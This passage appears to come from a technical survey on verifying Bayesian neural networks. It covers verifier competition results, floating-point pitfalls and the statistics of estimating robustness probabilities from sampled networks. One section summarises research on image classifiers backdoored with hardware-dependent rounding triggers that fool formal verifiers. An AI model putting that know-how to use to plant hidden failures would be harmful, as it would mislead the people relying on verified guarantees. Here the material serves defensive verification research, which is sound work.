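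Cardelli and colleagues used the attacks FGSM and PGD instead of a verifier for their larger experiments, on all ten digits and on traffic signs. They counted a sampled network as robust if the attack failed. Apart from sampling error, the result is an upper limit on the robustness probability, and a stronger attack could lower it. The results differed slightly between the two attacks, which they attributed to FGSM being weaker.

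### From 2019 to the current verifiers

In their formal verification experiments, Cardelli and colleagues used a reachability method that Ruan and colleagues published in 2018. It computes a range that is guaranteed to contain the network's output over T, along with two points of T where the output is lowest and highest. In a problem with two classes, such as telling ones from sevens, the two probabilities add up to one, so a single number describes the output and checking the property at the worse of the two points is enough for a verdict. The worse point is where this number is furthest from its value at the test image or, in the label version, where the drawn label is least likely.

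The method did not scale well. The network had only 512 hidden units, but Cardelli and colleagues still had to restrict T to changes in one small part of the image, such as a piece of a stroke. Their verified results therefore provide little evidence about robustness to an attacker who can change the whole image.

Verifiers have improved a great deal since then. In VNN-COMP, the organisers run all tools on cloud machines of equal cost. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and an undecided one earns nothing. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each of the 24 benchmarks in the main track gets 100. Ladner and colleagues report these results for the top five tools in 2026:

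| Verifier | Score | Solved, out of 3,373 | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | 1149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |

α,β-CROWN has won every year since 2021. Vibecheck is new, and its two developers had an AI coding agent, Claude Code, write it over two months. Both tools combine linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor.

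The solved instances include a network with 138 million parameters, for which α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties. However, some of these properties let only a few pixels change, and size is only one source of difficulty in verification. For another benchmark, α,β-CROWN ran on 60,000 problems from six much smaller image classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. It timed out on about 5% of the problems overall and on 14% for one of the networks, even though the classifiers had been trained in a way that makes robustness easier to prove. Networks sampled from a posterior normally have not been trained this way, so verifying them may well time out more often.

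Verification time matters more for a BNN than for a single network, because the estimate needs verdicts on many sampled networks for each input. With Le and Cao's five-minute limit per network, verifying 300 sampled networks could take up to 25 hours for one image. The estimate also has to account for any networks that the verifier leaves undecided.

### Rounding errors and deployment

A sound verifier returns "robust" only if the property holds, but this guarantee normally applies to the network computed in exact real arithmetic. Computers round after every operation, and the result can depend on the order of the operations. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 gives 0 when evaluated from left to right, because 2^24 + 1 has no exact representation and rounds down to 2^24. In 64-bit arithmetic the result is 1.

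Szász and colleagues used sums like this one to build networks that behave differently on different machines. They took a digit classifier that its developers had trained to be robust and added a few units that detect how the computer carries out a sum. Depending on the result, the network either works normally or gives wrong answers. Two versions react to the precision of the arithmetic, and three react to the order of the additions. When the trigger was active, accuracy fell from 98.11% to 0.11%. In one of the order-based versions, running on a graphics processor, classifying images one at a time instead of ten at a time was enough to activate the trigger.

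Szász and colleagues then ran ten verifier configurations on the first 100 test images. Three of the configurations were of β-CROWN, a predecessor of today's α,β-CROWN. A verifier passed if it certified no image as robust, since each of these networks could fail completely on some machine. None of the ten passed with the precision trigger. All ten passed with the easiest of the three order triggers, four with the second, and none with the hardest. The hardest trigger was not active in any of the eight environments they tried, so that failure is more theoretical than the one with the precision trigger.

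Someone had to choose the weights of these networks very carefully, so a random draw from a posterior is extremely unlikely to contain such a trigger. The result is more worrying if an untrusted source supplies the BNN, because they could give the crucial weights almost no variance in q, so that nearly every draw contains the trigger. Without an attacker, rounding matters mainly when the smallest margin is very close to zero.

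But ordinary rounding can also produce wrong verdicts. Le and Cao cite a benchmark that targets floating-point errors, on which 3% of verification tools' verdicts were wrong. They also mention that in the 2025 competition the same tool sometimes gave different results on different hardware. For 2026 the organisers tightened how they check counterexamples. A tool gets full credit for a counterexample that misses the required output by up to 10^−4, but only a counterexample that meets the requirement exactly can prove another tool's "robust" verdict wrong.

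A false "robust" verdict is harder to detect than a false counterexample. On a benchmark of vision transformers, the tool ACT returned "robust" for all 200 instances, while α,β-CROWN could prove only 123. These verdicts may all be correct. But the benchmark's designers had removed most instances with known counterexamples, and no tool found a counterexample for any of the remaining ones, so the competition would have given ACT full marks even if some of its verdicts were wrong.

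Szász and colleagues offer no verifier that solves the problem in general, but they note that bound propagation gives a real guarantee if the deployed network always adds numbers in the same known order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding as the network. For a BNN, this means storing each draw in the format the system will use and verifying those rounded weights.

### Reusing work between draws

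The sampled networks differ only in their weights, and T and S are the same for all of them. Yet the algorithm of Cardelli and colleagues keeps only the counts from one draw to the next. Some computation could be saved without new theory.

When HMC rejects a proposal, it counts the current weights again as the next sample, so some sampled networks are exact repeats. A repeated network has the same verdict and doesn't need to be verified again. At an acceptance rate of two thirds, reusing verdicts avoids about a third of the verifier runs if every step of the chain is used.

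One can also test each new draw on all the counterexamples found so far, because adversarial examples often fool several networks. Each test takes one prediction. If the new network fails on any of them, that failure proves it is not robust, so the verdict is as reliable as any other.

A proof of robustness doesn't carry over in the same way, because the bounds depend on the weights, but the verifier can reuse the plan of the proof. Any slopes α between 0 and 1 give valid bounds for any weights, so it can start from the slopes that worked for the previous draw. It can also reuse the list of splits, because the cases "on" and "off" cover everything whatever the weights are. It then computes bounds only for the final parts. If the earlier proof ended with N parts, it needed 2N − 1 bound computations. The new one needs N if all the bounds are positive, which saves almost half. If some bounds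 are negative, the verifier continues splitting those parts. A bad plan makes verification slower but can't lead to a false proof.

Shubham Ugare and others have developed methods of this kind, called incremental verification and proof transfer, for networks that change only a little. It is unclear how much these methods would save on posterior samples, where two draws can differ in every weight. Variational inference with small standard deviations produces networks that are all close to the mean-weight network, so the same splits may well work for most of them, but HMC draws can lie much further apart. Le and Cao trained ten digit classifiers from different random seeds, and the share of images for which the verifier could prove robustness differed by as much as 83 percentage points between them. These classifiers are not posterior samples, but the difference suggests that a plan that works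 for one such network may be of little use for another.

VNN-COMP gives developers little reason to work on sharing computation between instances, since it treats each one as a separate problem with its own time limit. Ladner and colleagues suggest a batch-processing mode for future competitions. A BNN would be a natural test case because it provides hundreds of networks to check against a single property. A more radical way to share computation is to compute bounds for a whole box of weights at once instead of counting samples.

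## Estimating the probability from a fixed number of samples

Drawing and verifying a network is like tossing a biased coin that lands on "robust" with probability P_safe. Estimating P_safe from n such tosses is a standard problem in statistics.

### Verdicts as coin tosses

Let X_i be 1 if the i-th sampled network is robust and 0 if it is not. Statisticians call such a yes-or-no experiment a Bernoulli trial. If k of the n networks are robust, the estimate is their share,

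p̂ = (X₁ + … + X_n) / n = k/n.

From here on, p is short for P_safe. Each X_i has mean p, so p̂ also has mean p and is an unbiased estimate. This is true even for n = 1, when the estimate can only be 0 or 1. If the draws are independent, the standard deviation of p̂ is √(p(1 − p)/n), which shrinks as n grows.

All this assumes that every draw comes from q, independently of the others, and that every verdict is correct. (Successive HMC draws are not independent, so they need extra care.)

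In the two-weight example, P_safe was 0.941. Of 292 sampled networks, about 275 would be robust on average, with a standard deviation of 4, so p̂ would typically miss the true value by about 0.014. For a real BNN, we don't know p and therefore can't calculate this standard deviation, so a guarantee has to hold for any value of p.

### The Okamoto bound

The aim is to choose n so that p̂ differs from p by more than θ with probability at most γ. In *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (2025), Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues credit the usual formula for n to Okamoto, who proved the underlying inequality in 1959. Others call the formula the Hoeffding bound, after a more general inequality, and Cardelli and colleagues call it the Chernoff bound.

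To derive it, take any λ > 0. The estimate is too high by at least θ exactly when e^(λn(p̂ − p)) is at least e^(λnθ). By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity reaches a level c with probability at most its mean divided by c, so

Prob(p̂ − p ≥ θ) ≤ e^(−λnθ) · E[e^(λn(p̂ − p))].

Because the draws are independent, the mean on the right is a product of n identical factors E[e^(λ(X − p))], one for each network. Hoeffding showed that each factor is at most e^(λ²/8), whatever p is. The whole right-hand side is then at most e^(n(λ²/8 − λθ)). This is smallest at λ = 4θ, which gives

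Prob(p̂ − p ≥ θ) ≤ e^(−2nθ²).

The same bound applies to estimates that are too low, so the probability of missing by θ or more in either direction is at most 2e^(−2nθ²). This is no larger than γ if

n ≥ ln(2/γ) / (2θ²).

Cardelli and colleagues used θ = γ = 0.075. These values give ln(2/0.075) / (2 · 0.075²) = 3.283 / 0.01125 ≈ 291.9, so 292 samples are enough. Increasing precision takes many more samples than increasing confidence. Cutting γ to a tenth, 0.0075, raises n only to 497, but halving θ raises it to 1,168.

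The number of samples needed does not depend on the number of weights, because the estimate uses only one yes-or-no answer per sampled network. The two-weight network and the traffic sign network, which has more than four million weights, both need 292 samples. Verifying each sample takes longer for a larger network.

The bound is conservative. The term λ²/8 allows for the largest variance a yes-or-no variable can have, 1/4, which occurs at p = 0.5. Even there, an estimate from 292 samples is off by more than 0.075 only about 1.2% of the time, although γ allows 7.5%. In the two-weight example, an error of 0.075 would be more than five standard deviations, so it would almost never happen. Cardelli and colleagues also found the bound too conservative and combined it with the Massart bounds, which allow sampling to stop earlier if p is near 0 or 1.

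### Intervals that use the observed count

The Okamoto bound gives the same margin of error whether half or all of the sampled networks are robust. A confidence interval computed from the count k can improve on this. The interval's coverage is the share of repeated experiments in which it would contain p. A 95% interval is valid if its coverage is at least 95% for every possible p.

The Clopper–Pearson interval, which dates from 1934, asks which values of p are compatible with the count. Its lower limit L and upper limit U solve

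Prob(k or more robust networks, if p = L) = γ/2,
Prob(k or fewer robust networks, if p = U) = γ/2.

Suppose that 190 of 200 sampled networks are robust, and γ = 0.05. If p were 0.910, 190 or more networks would be robust in only 2.5% of experiments, and in even fewer if p were smaller. The lower limit is therefore 0.910. The upper limit, found in the same way, is 0.976. Pires and Amado (2008) point out in *Interval Estimators for a Binomial Proportion* that the limits are quantiles of the Beta distribution, so the equations don't have to be solved by trial and error. In R, the limits are qbeta(γ/2, k, n−k+1) and qbeta(1−γ/2, k+1, n−k). If all networks are robust, the upper limit is 1, and if none are, the lower limit is 0.

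The interval from L to U contains the true p with probability at least 1 − γ. L exceeds p only if the count is so high that, under the true p, a count at least that high has probability below γ/2. L therefore exceeds p with probability below γ/2, and by the same argument, U falls below p with probability below γ/2. The coverage is usually somewhat higher than 1 − γ because counts are whole numbers, so the tail probabilities can't equal γ/2 exactly for every p.

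The Wilson interval uses the normal distribution instead. For large n, the difference between p̂ and p is approximately normal, so an interval can consist of all p that satisfy

|p̂ − p| ≤ z · √(p(1 − p)/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation for the two limits. The continuity correction allows for the fact that p̂ moves in steps of 1/n while the normal distribution is smooth. It replaces the left-hand side with |p̂ − p| − 1/(2n), which makes the interval slightly wider.

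The textbook normal interval, also called the Wald interval, avoids the quadratic equation by putting p̂ in place of p under the root:

p̂ ± z · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

With 200 samples and 95% confidence, the four methods give these intervals:

| Robust networks | Okamoto | Clopper–Pearson | Wilson, corrected | Textbook normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | [0.404, 0.596] | [0.429, 0.571] | [0.429, 0.571] | [0.431, 0.569] |
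| 190 | [0.854, 1] | [0.910, 0.976] | [0.907, 0.974] | [0.920, 0.980] |
| 200 | [0.904, 1] | [0.982, 1] | [0.977, 1] | [1, 1] |

An interval can also be used to decide whether P_safe reaches a required level. P_safe meets the requirement if the lower limit is above that level and fails it if the upper limit is below. If 190 of 200 sampled networks are robust and the required level is 0.95, the Clopper–Pearson interval contains values both below and above 0.95, so these samples don't settle whether P_safe meets the requirement. The point estimate is exactly 0.95, but it doesn't show this uncertainty.

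### Where the normal interval fails

If every sampled network is robust, the textbook interval has zero width and puts P_safe at exactly 1, even after only ten samples. This is a serious defect for BNNs, because the networks sampled from a highly robust BNN are often all robust.

If a BNN has P_safe = 0.999, the probability that 500 sampled networks are all robust is 0.999^500, or about 0.61. In 61% of experiments, the textbook method would therefore return the interval [1, 1], which does not contain 0.999. Its coverage is at most 39%, well below the nominal 95%. Budde and colleagues also found coverage of about 39% when they applied the normal interval to a small random process whose average depends on an equally rare event.

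The same problem occurs near 0, where all the sampled networks may fail. No sample size removes it, since for any n there is a p close enough to 1 that a sample without failures is likely. The approximation is much better between the extremes, as the row for 100 robust networks in the table suggests.

Pires and Amado compared twenty interval formulas by computing their exact coverage for sample sizes from 10 to 1,000 and 5,000 values of p. At the 95% level, only three formulas kept their coverage at or above 95%, allowing for a tolerance of half a percentage point and a few exceptions. Two of these were Clopper–Pearson and Wilson with the continuity correction. Without the correction, Wilson's coverage fell as low as 84%. An interval from Bayes' rule with a uniform prior on p contains p 95% of the time on average over all values of p. But its coverage was only 79% for some values, and someone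 testing one particular BNN has no reason to think its p is typical.

The published version of the paper by Budde and colleagues lists the corrected Wilson interval among the methods that are not valid, because its coverage can be too low at high confidence levels when p is close to 0 or 1. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) had stated that the interval is always valid, and the 2024 preprint of Budde and colleagues' paper repeated this and recommended the interval alongside Clopper–Pearson.

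A calculation confirms the later view. Suppose one of 200 sampled networks fails. At 99% confidence, the corrected Wilson interval then has an upper limit of 0.99984. If P_safe is just above this limit, the interval excludes it whenever at least one network fails, which happens in about 3% of experiments. This is three times the permitted 1% and matches the minimum coverage of 97% that Pires and Amado found for this formula at the 99% level. The error matters little in practice, because the interval ends at 0.99984 when the true value is, for example, 0.99985. But the Clopper–Pearson interval is the better default, because it is proven to reach the stated coverage for every p and takes no more effort to compute. Some valid intervals are shorter, including one based on a proposal by Sterne that Pires and Amado examined. It is 2% to 3% shorter on average but more complicated to compute.

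### How many samples the better intervals save

A user who wants a certain precision has to choose n before seeing how many trials succeed. Meggendorfer and colleagues proved that the Clopper–Pearson interval is widest when half of the trials succeed, and the same holds for the corrected Wilson interval except at very small n. The user can therefore choose the smallest n at which the interval for p̂ = 0.5 is no wider than 2θ. The interval will then be narrow enough for any count, and its midpoint will lie within θ of the true value with the promised confidence.

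For 95% confidence and an error of at most 0.01, Budde and colleagues calculated that the Okamoto bound needs 18,445 samples and Clopper–Pearson 9,701. Their preprint gave 9,700 for the corrected Wilson interval. With a limit of five minutes per network, as in Le and Cao's experiments, verifying the samples one after another could take up to 64 days with the Okamoto bound and 34 days with the other two. At the looser setting of Cardelli and colleagues, θ = γ = 0.075, the Okamoto bound needs 292 samples and Clopper–Pearson about 150.

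For small θ, the Okamoto bound needs 2 · ln(2/γ)/z² times as many samples as an interval based on the normal distribution, which is 1.92 times as many for γ = 0.05 and 1.40 times as many for γ = 0.001. Meggendorfer and colleagues proved that the corrected Wilson interval's advantage always shrinks as γ gets smaller but never disappears.

If p is far from one half, the interval is much narrower than planned. With 292 samples that are all robust and γ = 0.075, the Clopper–Pearson interval is [0.989, 1], while the Okamoto bound gives only [0.925, 1]. Using the tighter formula adds no work for the verifier. The usual guarantee does not apply if the user instead tries to save samples by recomputing the interval after every verdict and stopping once it is narrow enough.

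Existing software often uses a worse method. In the extended version of their paper, Budde and colleagues survey tools for statistical model checking, which uses the same statistics to estimate probabilities in random systems by simulation. Of the eight tools that can estimate a probability from a fixed number of runs, three use the Okamoto bound by default, two use Clopper–Pearson, and three use formulas that are not valid for every p.

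### When every sampled network is robust

If all n sampled networks are robust, the Clopper–Pearson calculation needs no Beta distribution. Usually the user then cares only about a lower limit, so the whole failure probability γ can go to that side. The limit L is the value at which n passes in a row have probability γ:

Lⁿ = γ, so L = γ^(1/n).

With γ = 0.05, 59 passes out of 59 support the statement that P_safe is at least 0.95, because 0.95^59 is 0.0485. 58 out of 58 are not quite enough, because 0.95^58 is 0.051, which is above γ. Supporting a lower limit of 0.99 takes 299 passes out of 299, and 0.999 takes 2,995 out of 2,995. When all n networks pass, the upper limit on the share of networks that are not robust is about 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is about 3. UPPAAL's *Confidence Intervals*, a documentation page for a verification tool, mentions this "rule of three" and notes that 30 successes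 in a row support a lower limit of 0.9.

These numbers are for one-sided confidence. The two-sided 95% interval uses half of γ for the upper limit, so a lower limit of 0.95 requires 72 passes and a lower limit of 0.99 requires 368.

A plan that allows no failures needs the fewest samples, but even a good BNN can fail it. If P_safe is 0.99, the probability that 59 sampled networks are all robust is only 55%. A plan that allows one failure needs 93 samples to support a lower limit of 0.95 on P_safe, and the same BNN passes it with probability 76%. For a lower limit of 0.99, allowing one failure raises the number of samples from 299 to 473. The user has to choose a plan in advance, because extending the sample from 59 to 93 after seeing one failure gives the BNN two chances to pass. The probability of wrongly accepting a BNN with P_safe just below 0.95 is then higher than 5%.

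### Undecided verdicts

So far, we have assumed that the verifier can decide whether each sampled network is robust, as Cardelli and colleagues do for their algorithm. But the verifier might prove 150 of 200 sampled networks robust, find counterexamples for 20 and run out of time on the other 30.

The true number of robust networks in this sample is at least 150, if none of the undecided ones are robust, and at most 180, if all of them are. Their share therefore lies in

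[150/200, 180/200] = [0.75, 0.90].

Leaving out the undecided networks would give 150/170, or 0.88. This assumes that they are robust as often as the decided ones, which nobody has checked. The estimate could be too low, because a proof of robustness has to cover all of T and tends to take longer than finding a counterexample, so many of the undecided networks may be robust. It could also be too high, because networks whose smallest margin is close to zero are hard for a verifier to decide, and some of these have counterexamples that are difficult to find.

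Drawing a new network whenever the verifier times out has the same effect as leaving out the undecided networks. Either way, the sample comes only from the networks in q that the verifier can decide. A less obvious version of this mistake can happen when many verifiers run in parallel. If the user starts 300 runs and uses the first 200 that finish, networks with quick verdicts are over-represented.

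The range [0.75, 0.90] describes only these 200 networks. To get an interval for P_safe, one also has to allow for sampling error, and this is easy with Clopper–Pearson. Take the lower limit that belongs to a count of 150 and the upper limit that belongs to a count of 180. At 95% confidence, they are 0.684 and 0.938, so the interval is

[0.684, 0.938].

Let R be the unknown number of robust networks among the 200. Both Clopper–Pearson limits rise with the count, and R is between 150 and 180, so the lower limit for R is at least 0.684 and the upper limit is at most 0.938. The combined interval therefore contains the interval we would compute if we knew R. That interval has at least 95% coverage, so the combined interval does too. This holds regardless of why the verifier could not reach a result for some networks or what kind of networks they were.

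With ten times as many draws and the same proportions, the interval would shrink to about [0.73, 0.91]. Drawing still more networks can't make it narrower than [0.75, 0.90] on average unless the verifier decides a larger share of them. The midpoint of that range, 0.825, could be wrong by as much as 0.075 even without sampling error, which is all the error that Cardelli and colleagues allowed.

Spending computing time on the undecided networks can therefore be better than spending it on new draws. Suppose a longer time limit settles 20 of the 30, and 15 of these are robust. The counts are then 165 robust, 25 not robust and 10 undecided, and the range for the sample narrows to [0.825, 0.875]. Returning to undecided networks does not distort the result, because the sample stays the same. The user can also treat these networks differently from one another, for example by giving more time to those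 whose bounds are almost good enough for a proof.

### One-sided checkers

An attack can only refute robustness, and a verifier that computes bounds without splitting can only prove it. Either check can therefore be inconclusive, and recording every result as a pass or a failure biases the estimate.

Let a be the probability that a robust network fails the check, and b the probability that a network that is not robust passes it. The share of passes then has the mean

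p · (1 − a) + (1 − p) · b.

A sound but incomplete verifier never passes a network that is not robust, so b = 0 and the mean is p · (1 − a). Counting undecided networks as failures therefore lowers the estimate. An attack never finds a counterexample for a robust network, so a = 0 and the mean is p + (1 − p) · b. Counting every failed attack as a pass therefore raises the estimate.

The table shows the resulting means for a verifier that can't prove robustness for 20% of the robust networks and an attack that misses 20% of the non-robust ones.

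| True P_safe | Mean with the incomplete verifier | Mean with the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.28 |

The verifier's bias is largest for robust BNNs, because there are more robust networks that it can fail to prove robust. The attack's bias is largest for fragile BNNs, because there are more counterexamples for it to miss. At P_safe = 0.95 the attack gives almost the right answer, but a BNN with P_safe = 0.8 and an attack that misses 80% of the fragile networks would give about the same share of passes, so that share alone isn't enough to tell the two cases apart.

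Taking more samples doesn't reduce either bias. With 18,445 samples and a true P_safe of 0.5, the attack in the table would produce an estimate within 0.01 of 0.60 at least 95% of the time. The confidence interval would then be narrow and exclude the true value. The interval is still valid for the probability that a sampled network passes the check, but that probability is different from P_safe.

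Each kind of checker still gives a valid limit on one side. The lower confidence limit from a sound verifier is also a lower limit for P_safe, because any safe networks it fails to prove can only raise the true count. If 59 out of 59 networks pass such a verifier, P_safe is at least 0.95 with 95% confidence, even if the verifier is incomplete. The upper confidence limit from an attack is likewise an upper limit for P_safe. Running both on the same draws gives the interval for undecided verdicts, with networks that have neither a proof nor a counterexample counted as undecided.

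Wrong verdicts, for instance from rounding errors, can shift the estimate in either direction. If a checker is wrong about a share e of the sampled networks, p̂ changes by at most e, and by less if some errors cancel. A user who can bound e can widen the interval by that bound at both ends. But users usually can't bound e, because false "robust" verdicts are hard to detect.

When Cardelli and colleagues used only attacks in their experiments, the error bound of 0.075 applied to the probability that the attack fails on a sampled network. If the attack fails on all 59 sampled networks, we can be 95% confident that it would fail on at least 95% of the networks in q, but P_safe could still be 0 if the attack misses every counterexample.

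## Stopping as soon as the estimate is precise enough

A sample size fixed in advance has to be large enough for the worst case, in which half of the sampled networks are robust. If the first hundred networks are all robust, further verifier runs add little. At five minutes per network, stopping after 94 runs instead of 292 would save up to 16 hours for one image. Cardelli and colleagues therefore check after every verdict whether they can stop. They count violations, so p is the probability of a violation, 1 − P_safe, until we return to P_safe.

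### The Massart bound

Instead of the worst-case variance of 1/4 behind the Okamoto bound, a bound that Pascal Massart published in 1990 uses a variance close to the true one. For p below one half, it requires

n ≥ (2/θ²) · ln(2/γ) · v, with v = (p + θ/3)(1 − p − θ/3).

When p is above one half, p and 1 − p swap places in the Massart bound. Setting v = 1/4 gives the Okamoto bound. With θ = γ = 0.075, both bounds require 292 samples at p = 0.5, but at p = 0.05 the Massart bound requires only 81.

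The θ/3 comes from a short calculation. Choosing the best λ in the derivation of the Okamoto bound, without Hoeffding's simplification, gives

Prob(p̂ − p ≥ θ) ≤ e^(−nD), with D = ∫ (θ − t) / ((p + t)(1 − p − t)) dt,

where t runs from 0 to θ. D is the KL divergence between a coin with probability p + θ and one with probability p. The weights θ − t add up to θ²/2, and the average of t under these weights is θ/3. Since 1/(x(1 − x)) is a convex function, its weighted average is at least its value at the average point, so D is at least θ²/(2v).

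Jegourel, Sun and Dong (2017), in *Sequential Schemes for Frequentist Estimation of Properties in Statistical Model Checking*, state the two-sided bound under the condition θ < min(p, 1 − p). With θ = 0.075, this excludes every p below 0.075 or above 0.925, where early stopping saves the most samples. Cardelli and colleagues do not mention the condition, but the omission is harmless. The calculation above holds whenever p + θ is below 1, so it still limits the probability of overestimating p by more than θ when p is smaller than θ. Underestimating by more than θ is then impossible, because p̂ can't be negative. The same argument works for p near 1. In practice, though, an error bound of 0.075 is coarse at these extremes, since an estimate of 0 is compatible with both p = 0.001 and p = 0.07.

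### Algorithm 1

The Massart bound depends on p, which is the unknown quantity. Jegourel and colleagues get around this with a confidence interval [a, b] for p, and use the value in it that requires the most samples. They split the failure probability γ into two parts: α for the chance that the interval misses p, and γ − α for the chance that the estimate is too far off anyway. Algorithm 1 of Cardelli and colleagues follows this scheme:

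1. Compute the Okamoto sample size, and make it the current target. Set the number of trials n and the number of violations k to zero.
2. Draw a weight vector from q. For the label version of the property, also draw a label for the test input.
3. Run the verifier on the sampled network. Add 1 to n, and add 1 to k if the network violates the property.
4. Update the estimate p̂ = k/n and compute a confidence interval for p at level 1 − α.
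5. Compute the Massart sample size with γ − α in place of γ, and with p replaced by b if b is below one half or by a if a is above one half.
6. Make the smaller of the Massart and Okamoto sizes the new target. If n has reached it, return p̂. Otherwise, go back to step 2.

Cardelli and colleagues used θ = γ = 0.075 and α = 0.05. If the upper end b of the interval is at most 0.1, the target is at most

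(2/0.075²) · ln(2/0.025) · 0.125 · 0.875 = 170.4,

so 171 samples are enough. If the lower end a is at least 0.9, the paper gives 181. By symmetry the two numbers should be equal, and the difference comes from a wrong sign. The proof by Jegourel and colleagues leads to a factor a − θ/3 for values above one half, but their theorem has a + θ/3, and Cardelli and colleagues adopted it. The slip only makes the algorithm more cautious. When the relevant end of the interval lies between about 0.23 and 0.79, the Okamoto bound is the smaller one and the target is 292.

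Cardelli and colleagues do not say which kind of interval they computed. With Clopper–Pearson intervals, a run without violations stops after 94 networks, and one with a single violation among the first 94 can stop after 109. If about 10% of the networks violate the property, the run needs about 225 networks, and if more than roughly 17% do, it usually uses all 292.

These savings are relative to the Okamoto bound. Algorithm 1 needs fewer samples than the fixed Clopper–Pearson sample of about 150 networks only if less than about 4% of the networks violate the property, or nearly all of them do.

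The number of networks needed also depends on α. In *On the Sequential Massart Algorithm for Statistical Model Checking*, Jegourel, Sun and Dong (2018) found that the best α depends on p, so nobody can know it beforehand, but they recommend a value closer to 0 than to γ. Cardelli and colleagues set α to two thirds of γ. With α = 0.01, the run with 10% violations would take about 195 networks instead of 225.

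### Whether repeated checking breaks the guarantee

A simpler rule is to recompute a confidence interval after every sample and stop once its half-width is at most θ. This rule can fail even if the interval is valid for every fixed n. A long series of robust verdicts narrows the interval, while a failed verification can widen it, so sampling tends to stop when the estimate of P_safe is too high. Budde and colleagues calculated the rule's exact coverage with Clopper–Pearson intervals, for θ = 0.05 and 90% confidence, and found it below 90% for some values of p. In 200 simulated runs by Jegourel and colleagues with p = 0.3, θ = 0.02 and a nominal level of 95%, only 92% of the estimates came within θ of the true value.

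Algorithm 1 also checks after every sample, but it has a different stopping condition. In their 2018 paper, Jegourel and colleagues argue that this condition is correct for any number of successes and trials, because the chance of an error is at most α plus the Massart term. The proof in the appendix of their 2017 paper treats n as fixed. For one particular n, the argument can be made rigorous. If the interval contains p and n has reached the target, then n is also large enough for the true p, and the Massart bound applies. The total probability of the two ways to fail is then at most γ. But Algorithm 1 can stop at any n from 94 to 292, which gives it 199 chances to stop on a bad estimate. The proof bounds the risk at each n separately, not over the whole run.

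Budde and colleagues accept the Massart method as valid but describe it as a two-step procedure, whereas the published pseudocode updates the target after every sample. Their warning about repeated checking applies to rules that stop when an interval is narrow enough. So they neither prove Algorithm 1 correct nor give a case in which it fails. The closest rule they examined, by Chen, also relies on the Massart bound and checks after every sample. Its coverage stayed above the promised level in their calculations, although only one side of its guarantee has a proof.

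For Algorithm 1, a computer could settle the question at any given settings, using the approach that Budde and colleagues describe for sequential rules. Whether the algorithm stops depends only on k and n, and there are just 43,071 pairs with n up to 292. Let R(k, n) be the probability that a run reaches the pair (k, n). It starts with R(0, 0) = 1, and each pair passes its probability on:

R(k, n + 1) = (1 − p) · R(k, n) + p · R(k − 1, n).

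A pair (k, n) at which the algorithm stops contributes nothing to the R values of later pairs. For a given p, the exact probability of an error is the sum of R(k, n) over the stopping pairs where k/n differs from p by more than θ. One repeats this calculation for many values of p, including values on both sides of each k/n ± θ, because the error probability jumps at those points.

For Clopper–Pearson intervals and θ = γ = 0.075, a rougher hand calculation is enough. By a standard result on running averages, the bound e^(−nD) for a sample of size n also covers the chance that the running share is off by θ at n or any later point. The algorithm stops early only if the violation share is below about 17% or above about 85%, and at the lower end, larger shares lead to later stops. For example, if p = 0.2, stopping with a share below 0.125 would be an error. Shares just below 0.125 lead to a stop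 only after nearly 250 samples, and the bound for such a late error is about 1%. Adding the bounds for earlier stops and for runs that reach 292 samples gives a total error probability below 3% for every p, compared with the permitted 7.5%. Algorithm 1 therefore meets its guarantee at these settings. This does not prove the general claim, since a smaller θ gives the algorithm many more chances to stop.

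In simulations by Jegourel and colleagues with θ = 0.01 and 0.02, at least 99% of 200 runs using Clopper–Pearson intervals came within θ of the true value in every case they report. Coverage was worse with the textbook normal interval, falling to 92.5% at p = 0.01 with θ = 0.01, γ = 0.05 and α = 0.001. The normal interval has zero width as long as k = 0, so a run with no successes in its first 247 samples stops there and returns 0. If p is just above 0.01, this happens 8.4% of the time, and each time the estimate is off by more than θ. Jegourel and colleagues recommend the Agresti–Coull interval, which is also approximate but used up to 27% fewer samples without reducing coverage in their tests. It is not valid for every p, so Clopper–Pearson is the better choice for a user who wants a proof.

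With the settings used by Cardelli and colleagues, a run using the normal interval would stop after 38 networks if none of them had a violation. For p just above 0.075, that outcome alone has a probability of 5.2%, which is most of the allowed 7.5%.

### Pilot samples and shares of the error budget

One way to avoid the problem is to look at the results only once before fixing the sample size. The user verifies a small pilot sample, computes a confidence interval from it, and chooses the size of a second sample using the value in the interval that requires the most networks. The proof is simple if the final estimate uses only the second sample, because that sample's size doesn't depend on its own verdicts. For instance, a user might verify 50 pilot networks and allow the pilot interval a failure probability of 0.025. If none of the 50 violates the property, the interval's upper end is 0.084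 and the Massart bound requires 128 more networks, or 178 in total. If half of them violate it, the second sample needs 328 networks, and the total of 378 is more than the Okamoto bound would have required without a pilot.

Another option is to check repeatedly but allow a smaller probability of failure at each check. Parmentier and Legay, in *Adaptive Stopping Algorithms Based on Concentration Inequalities*, give the check after t samples the share γ/(t(t + 1)) of the failure probability. These shares add up to γ over all t, so the guarantee covers the whole run. This takes many samples if each check uses Hoeffding's inequality. For θ = γ = 0.075, the condition 2tθ² ≥ ln(2t(t + 1)/γ) first holds at t = 1,604. In one of their experiments, with an event of probability 0.001, a method of this type needed about 20 million samples, while the Okamoto bound needed 3.8 million. A similar method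 that uses the observed variance needed only 230,000. Parmentier and Legay also suggest checking less often, at sample sizes that grow by a constant factor. This leaves more of γ for each check but can overshoot the ideal stopping point by about that factor.

Frey's 2010 method instead uses a stricter confidence level, chosen so that the simple stopping rule is valid when applied after every sample. According to Budde and colleagues, finding this level becomes very hard at sample sizes between about 100 and 1,000. Jegourel and colleagues could not compute the level for θ below 0.1 because the number of possible verdict sequences exceeded what their software could represent. The recursion for R(k, n) uses probabilities instead of counts, which avoids this overflow, so the method should be feasible for n up to 292.

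### Confidence sequences

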